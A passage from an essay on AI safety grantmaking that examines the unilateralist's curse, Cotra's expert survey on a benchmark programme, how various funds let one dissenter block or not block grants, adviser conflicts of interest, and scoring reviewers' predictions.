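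If funders still disagree, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they hold a majority vote, or that each imagines how it would go. It isn't obvious who should vote. A vote among people able to do the work leaves out those who never learned how because they thought it harmful, as well as everyone else the work would affect. But someone who plans to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote.

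Biologists have shown this kind of restraint before. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for the research. Decades later, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such risks and consult outside experts. Neither arrangement depended on a new law. But the microbiologists largely knew who was doing the research, while an AI safety funder may not know who else is considering an application.

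The main objection to deferring to others is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not have been better off if people like him had always conformed. They reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that strong pressure to obey authority may have held people back too much in the past, so a bias towards acting alone could have been useful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on their admission for its argument.

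Whether the same is true of AI safety funding depends on whether other pressures favour approval or rejection. In 2026, budgets are growing faster than the number of people who can review applications, and new funds advertise their speed and tolerance of failure. Those pressures favour approval, so the curse probably makes matters worse.

### Cotra's survey

Before launching Open Philanthropy's benchmark programme in 2023, Ajeya Cotra asked other experts whether they would want to stop it, to find out if she was more optimistic about it than they were. She expected the programme to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought it would do more good than harm by convincing people that powerful AI might arrive soon (if that was true) and by supporting precautions that take effect when models reach certain abilities.

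Cotra invited 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She tried to include academics, policy experts, staff at AI companies and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is unusually pessimistic about AI. The invitees received a one-page summary of the risks and benefits and a four-page description of the projects she expected to fund. Thirty of them (64%) replied.

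Cotra first asked about their instinct, before deep thought or deference to others. Sixteen felt positive and 11 felt torn or found it complicated. The other three had no clear instinct or a negative one. Cotra then asked them to rate how independent their views were on a scale from 1 to 5, and 25 chose 4 or 5.

The most important question told respondents to ignore what else Open Philanthropy might do with its time and money. It asked, "would running this RFP be positive or negative", according to their view after considering everything. ("RFP" is a request for proposals.) The answers were:

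| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

A "positive" or "negative" answer meant that the respondent was about as confident as they ever get on disputed questions of AI strategy. Someone who is never more than 55% sure about such questions could choose either answer at 55%, so the 11 people who answered "positive" were not necessarily close to certain. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who answered "positive", wrote that he was not confident the programme would do more good than harm, only as confident as he ever was on such questions. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

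Nate Soares of MIRI had no idea whether the programme would help. He accepted that people need to see what AI can do, but thought there was a good chance that tests would miss the real problems and give a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once a test detected dangerous abilities, so even a good test might not help. He would have preferred work on hard limits to AI capabilities. Tests could help people set and enforce such limits, but he did not expect them to be used that way.

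Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on how much research on advanced agents the programme would fund. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training frontier language models on a wide variety of games, but that smaller runs adapting existing models, costing less than about $1 million, were probably worth the risk. A funder could make this distinction a grant condition by capping a grantee's spending on training, though the same money buys more capability as training gets cheaper.

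Jonathan Uesato was confident about the programme and even more confident about tests of dangerous abilities, which he thought were easier to interpret and less useful for advancing capabilities in general. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call shifted toward such tests.

### What the survey could settle

The 17 people who did not reply could not have reversed the majority, because even if all of them had been opposed, 25 of the 47 people invited (53%) would still have been positive or leaned that way. The choice of whom to invite matters more. Cotra asked respondents to suggest other people or schools of thought, and nobody did in the space provided, but that only shows that people on the list were satisfied with it. She argued that if 80% of such a group agreed, the dissenters would need much more weight to change the result. That is true for dissenters on the list, but a list with more people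 who think safety researchers should avoid all capabilities work might have produced a different majority.

Some respondents also had ties to the organiser or to AI companies. They included Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Paul Christiano, Cotra's husband. Because of the marriage, Cotra barred ARC Evals, part of the research centre he directed, from applying. These people are well qualified to answer, but their ties make the group less independent than its size suggests.

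One commenter thought an outside party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, her invitation began by saying what she wanted to launch, and respondents were not anonymous, so someone hoping for a grant might have softened a negative answer to "lean positive". The invitation also gave Cotra's opinion before asking for theirs. But she openly said that she expected acceleration, which is the strongest reason to object to the programme.

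The survey also asked about a single call that combined the agent benchmarks with the lower-risk studies of AI's effects, which Open Philanthropy later moved to a separate call. A respondent who liked the studies but had doubts about the benchmarks could have approved of the combined call, so the survey may overstate support for the benchmarks alone.

Cotra counted the four people with no idea among the 29 of 30 who would not vote to stop the programme. That is a fair reading if a project may go ahead unless people object to it. If a project needs positive support, the count is 25 of 30, or 83%. The benchmarks could go ahead on either reading. If a single objection could stop a project, the one person who leaned negative would have been enough to stop them.

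The objector's reasons might have been the most useful part of the survey. Counting votes makes sense when everyone has similar information, but a funder learns more from the reasons when one person knows something the others do not. Eight respondents allowed Cotra to publish some of their answers, and the objector was not among them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the objection was a vague worry or a specific route to harm that the others had missed.

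The survey is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was not alone in its optimism, at least among the experts it consulted. It is much weaker evidence that the benchmarks would do more good than harm, because most of those experts could have made the same mistake.

### Who can stop a grant

An adviser's warning is only useful if the people making the decision have to take it seriously. Catalyze Impact's pitch to donors described a foundation board whose members share in important decisions, including one from Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, and an independent safety researcher. It listed Kidd and another founder separately, on an advisory board. Foundation board members may be able to block a plan, but an adviser has to persuade someone. Kidd's suggestion that Catalyze recruit a specialist in dual-use research therefore leaves open what happens if the specialist advises against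 a plan.

The Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers scored grant applications from −5 to +5. A lead investigator scored each application, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 at first and later rose to 2.9. One manager's strong objection could therefore stop a grant, unless enough others strongly supported it. If two managers gave a project +4 and a third gave it −5, the average was +1 and the fund rejected it. But four scores of +5 outweighed one −5, because the average was 3.0.

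The S-process gives dissenters much less power. Each evaluator estimates how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. If the next dollar would do more good at a training programme than at a research group, the evaluator's money goes to the training programme until an extra dollar would do equal good at either, and then to both. Funders rank the evaluators in the same way, so a funder who trusts one evaluator most gives money through that person first. In its earlier rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used an algorithm that distributed money on behalf of each evaluator in turn.

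The fund states in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) that its system generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them like. Two of the twelve evaluators in that round publicly disowned a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, but the fund still recommended it. The fund also created an artificial evaluator by averaging all the evaluators' estimates, but this average accounted for only $1.69 million of the $19.01 million the fund recommended.

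Some money had gone out before the group finished its work. The fund let individuals make early "speculation grants", and recipients kept the full amount even if the group's final recommendation was smaller. A laboratory at the Australian National University received $480,000 in early funding, while the group recommended $32,000. The laboratory may well have deserved the money, but a warning from the group would have come too late to reduce it.

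Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), which announces his new platform, describes a similar process. When several funders want to support a project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose one funder has $2 million and wants to give the office-work test up to $100,000, and another has $1 million and wants to give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If a third funder thinks the test is dangerous, it can decline to pay but cannot block the other two. Habryka can refuse to handle a grant through his own organisations, but the funders can then send the money themselves.

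Funders can also give individuals a budget for immediate grants. They can review these grants first, have staff go through a simple checklist, or require no review. Requiring no review suits an applicant who cannot wait three months, but it also recreates the curse most directly, because one optimistic person can fund a project before anyone else has read the application.

Habryka deliberately made room for people who disagree, and a veto would defeat that purpose. The platform makes warnings easier to hear, because all funders and other evaluators can see evaluators' rankings by default, and funders can read or watch the evaluators' debates before committing money. But evaluators receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, so recommending a $400,000 grant earns $8,000, while arguing against someone else's earns nothing directly. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone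 Commons* that evaluators could game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. The risk of being noticed should deter evaluators who want funders' trust in later rounds, but it does less to encourage anyone to spend a week investigating a project they don't want to recommend.

| Arrangement | How it decides | Whether one warning can stop a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's survey | The funder considers the majority's view | Only by persuading the funder |
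| Advisory board | Staff and the formal board decide | Only by persuading them |
| Long-Term Future Fund | An average score has to pass a threshold | Often, unless the other scores are very high |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Money follows individual evaluators | No, but evaluators can disown a grant publicly |
| Lightcone Commons | Each funder controls its own money | No, but other funders can read the warning |

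### What an adviser needs to know

An adviser has to follow current capabilities research to judge whether a safety project will speed up AI. A specialist in AI ethics or grantmaking without that knowledge would probably have missed how the work on induction heads could help designers of rival models.

The adviser also has to know what developers lack, because a project helps them most when it fills a gap, as RLHF did. If agent developers already buy thousands of realistic tasks from companies such as Mechanize, the 300 in the office-work test will make little difference. But if those developers lack a reliable way to score the results, the scoring method is the part to keep private.

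Finally, the adviser has to understand how a result would reach a product. A method that works with a company's existing training software could be in use within weeks, but one that needs a new model design may never be used. A benchmark can spread because a few well-known companies report their scores on it. Founders may take their knowledge with them when they leave, as Epoch's founders did.

Knowledge like this goes out of date quickly, and the people with the latest knowledge mostly work at AI companies. They may own shares that rise in value if AI advances faster. Confidentiality agreements may also stop them from saying what their employer lacks, which is what the funder wants to know. Former employees can often speak more freely, but they may still own shares, and their knowledge of the company's needs may be a year old.

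The bias can also work against approval. An employee might warn a funder against a tool because it would help a competitor or expose a weakness in the employer's own models. Independent researchers have conflicts too. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* pointed out that in such a small field, evaluators will often be friends or former colleagues of the people they fund. Lightcone had waived its fees on the fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but the commenter thought that bias in who receives the money mattered more.

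Institutions have the same problem on a larger scale. According to UK AISI, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million available through the Alignment Project. OpenAI's experts could tell the fund a lot about which proposals companies would adopt, but they also have an interest in the answer.

Funders could reduce these conflicts by separating questions of fact from the decision. An engineer at an AI company can say whether teams like theirs would use a new training method, and how soon. Someone without shares in the company can then weigh the answer against the safety benefit. Funders could also ask engineers at two competing companies the same question, since they are unlikely to have the same commercial interest.

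Experience seems to affect how reviewers judge grants. One Long-Term Future Fund manager, explaining why it was hard to recruit colleagues, said that quite a few grants that look marginal to some people look clearly harmful to others, particularly to more experienced managers. If that is right, averaging everyone's opinion could give too little weight to the most informative one.

Even a good adviser will raise many false alarms. Suppose 4% of projects are seriously harmful, and an adviser warns about 60% of these and 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 projects, the adviser correctly warns about 24 and wrongly warns about 96, so only one warning in five is right. If a second adviser with the same accuracy independently agrees with a warning, the chance that the project is harmful rises from 20% to 60%.

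One warning may still be enough to stop a project if the possible harm is very large. If a project has a 20% chance of being harmful and would otherwise be worth +50, its expected value is +20 when the harm is −100 and −160 when the harm is −1000. To give such warnings weight without giving every adviser a permanent veto, a funder could let any one adviser suspend a grant until a second adviser reviews it, perhaps within two weeks. If the two disagreed, the funder could go ahead when the possible harm is limited and refuse when nobody can put an upper limit on it.

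### Experience from ordinary philanthropy

In 2025, the director of a US advocacy group went through the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The director found none who had made grants at a traditional foundation, and argued that they had therefore reinvented the job badly. The group had just stopped operating for lack of money after funders turned it down, so the director had a strong reason to be critical, but also recent experience of how the funders explained themselves.

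The main complaint was that the funders didn't score applications against written criteria. The director had spent five years helping to run annual funding rounds for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. In those rounds, a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Independent judges scored anything that was harder to count, and applicants could see their scores. The director thought funders should be able to overrule such scores, but should have to write down why.

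In response, one Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any fund that works well has formal criteria, and the director listed foundations that publish them. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would try to raise their scores with useless activity, such as holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The director proposed scoring the quality of the meetings too.

A third grantmaker had once liked the idea of counting "micro-dooms", or one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100 of them. The grantmaker later decided that accurate estimates were so difficult that funders mostly had to rely on judgement. The director thought a rough number would usually be better than none.

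Others disagreed about how much experience grantmakers need. A manager at Coefficient Giving said that people straight out of university often do well in general grantmaking roles, and named four team members who had moved a lot of money and helped shape strategy within 18 months. The manager made an exception for senior and specialist roles, and said the team could take on only so many beginners without more experienced managers. A commenter in the same discussion thought that people from other areas of philanthropy could transfer most of their skills and learn about AI on the job, but accepted that finding gaps in the field and helping to start new organisations takes more knowledge of AI safety.

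AI safety funders can learn more from ordinary philanthropy about procedure than about judging the risk of acceleration. A written form would ensure that the funder asked about side effects on every grant and had a record to check later. But the homelessness rubric worked because officials knew which results they wanted and could count them soon afterwards. The director conceded that AI governance has no such feedback, which also makes it hard to know how many points a criterion deserves. An experienced foundation officer reading the office-work proposal would quickly spot a padded budget but might not know whether an AI company would train on the tasks.

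One suggestion was to have foundation professionals review budgets, staffing and performance targets while part-time advisers assess the technical research. This seems sensible for large grants, but on a $30,000 grant the extra reviewer might cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

### Checking whether reviewers are right

Funders can test their reviewers by asking for predictions and later comparing them with what happened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* (2024) recommends that science funders ask reviewers to forecast a proposal's results instead of just grading it, and argues that checking the forecasts would encourage reviewers to become more accurate. First-time users of the method completed their reviews, which shows that it is practical but not that their forecasts were accurate. Among AI safety funders, Longview already gives donors numerical predictions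 about the grants it recommends.

For the office-work test, a reviewer could estimate the chance that a major AI company will report a score on it within two years. If one reviewer says 80%, another says 30%, and a company does report a score, the reviewers' Brier scores (lower is better) would be 0.04 and 0.49. After 50 such questions, the funder would have a fair idea of which reviewers understand how developers adopt new tests. It might still not know who can predict acceleration, because a company may report a score without training towards the benchmark.

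Predictions of serious harm are much harder to check because serious harm is rare. The adviser who catches 60% of harmful projects and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others will have an average Brier score of about 0.035 if their probabilities are accurate. Someone who gives every project a 4% chance of harm, and so never warns about any, will score about 0.038, which is only slightly worse. With 100 grants and only about four harmful ones, luck could easily put the person who never warns ahead. A funder would learn more from reading the adviser's reasons and checking the steps in them, such as whether a company adopted the method and how long it took.

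Funders also can't see what would have happened to the projects they stopped. If an adviser's warning always ended a project, nobody would find out whether it was a false alarm. One advantage of having no veto on Lightcone Commons is that some projects will get money despite a warning, and funders can follow what becomes of them.

The platform also collects several evaluators' rankings of the same applications. Funders could measure how closely these rankings agree by using the correlation that Ren and colleagues used for benchmarks. Low agreement would show that a grant depends heavily on who reads the application. High agreement would be harder to interpret, because evaluators who read each other's comments may be repeating them. To test whether advisers agree independently, a funder could ask two of them to assess the same 20 projects for side effects before either sees the other's answers.
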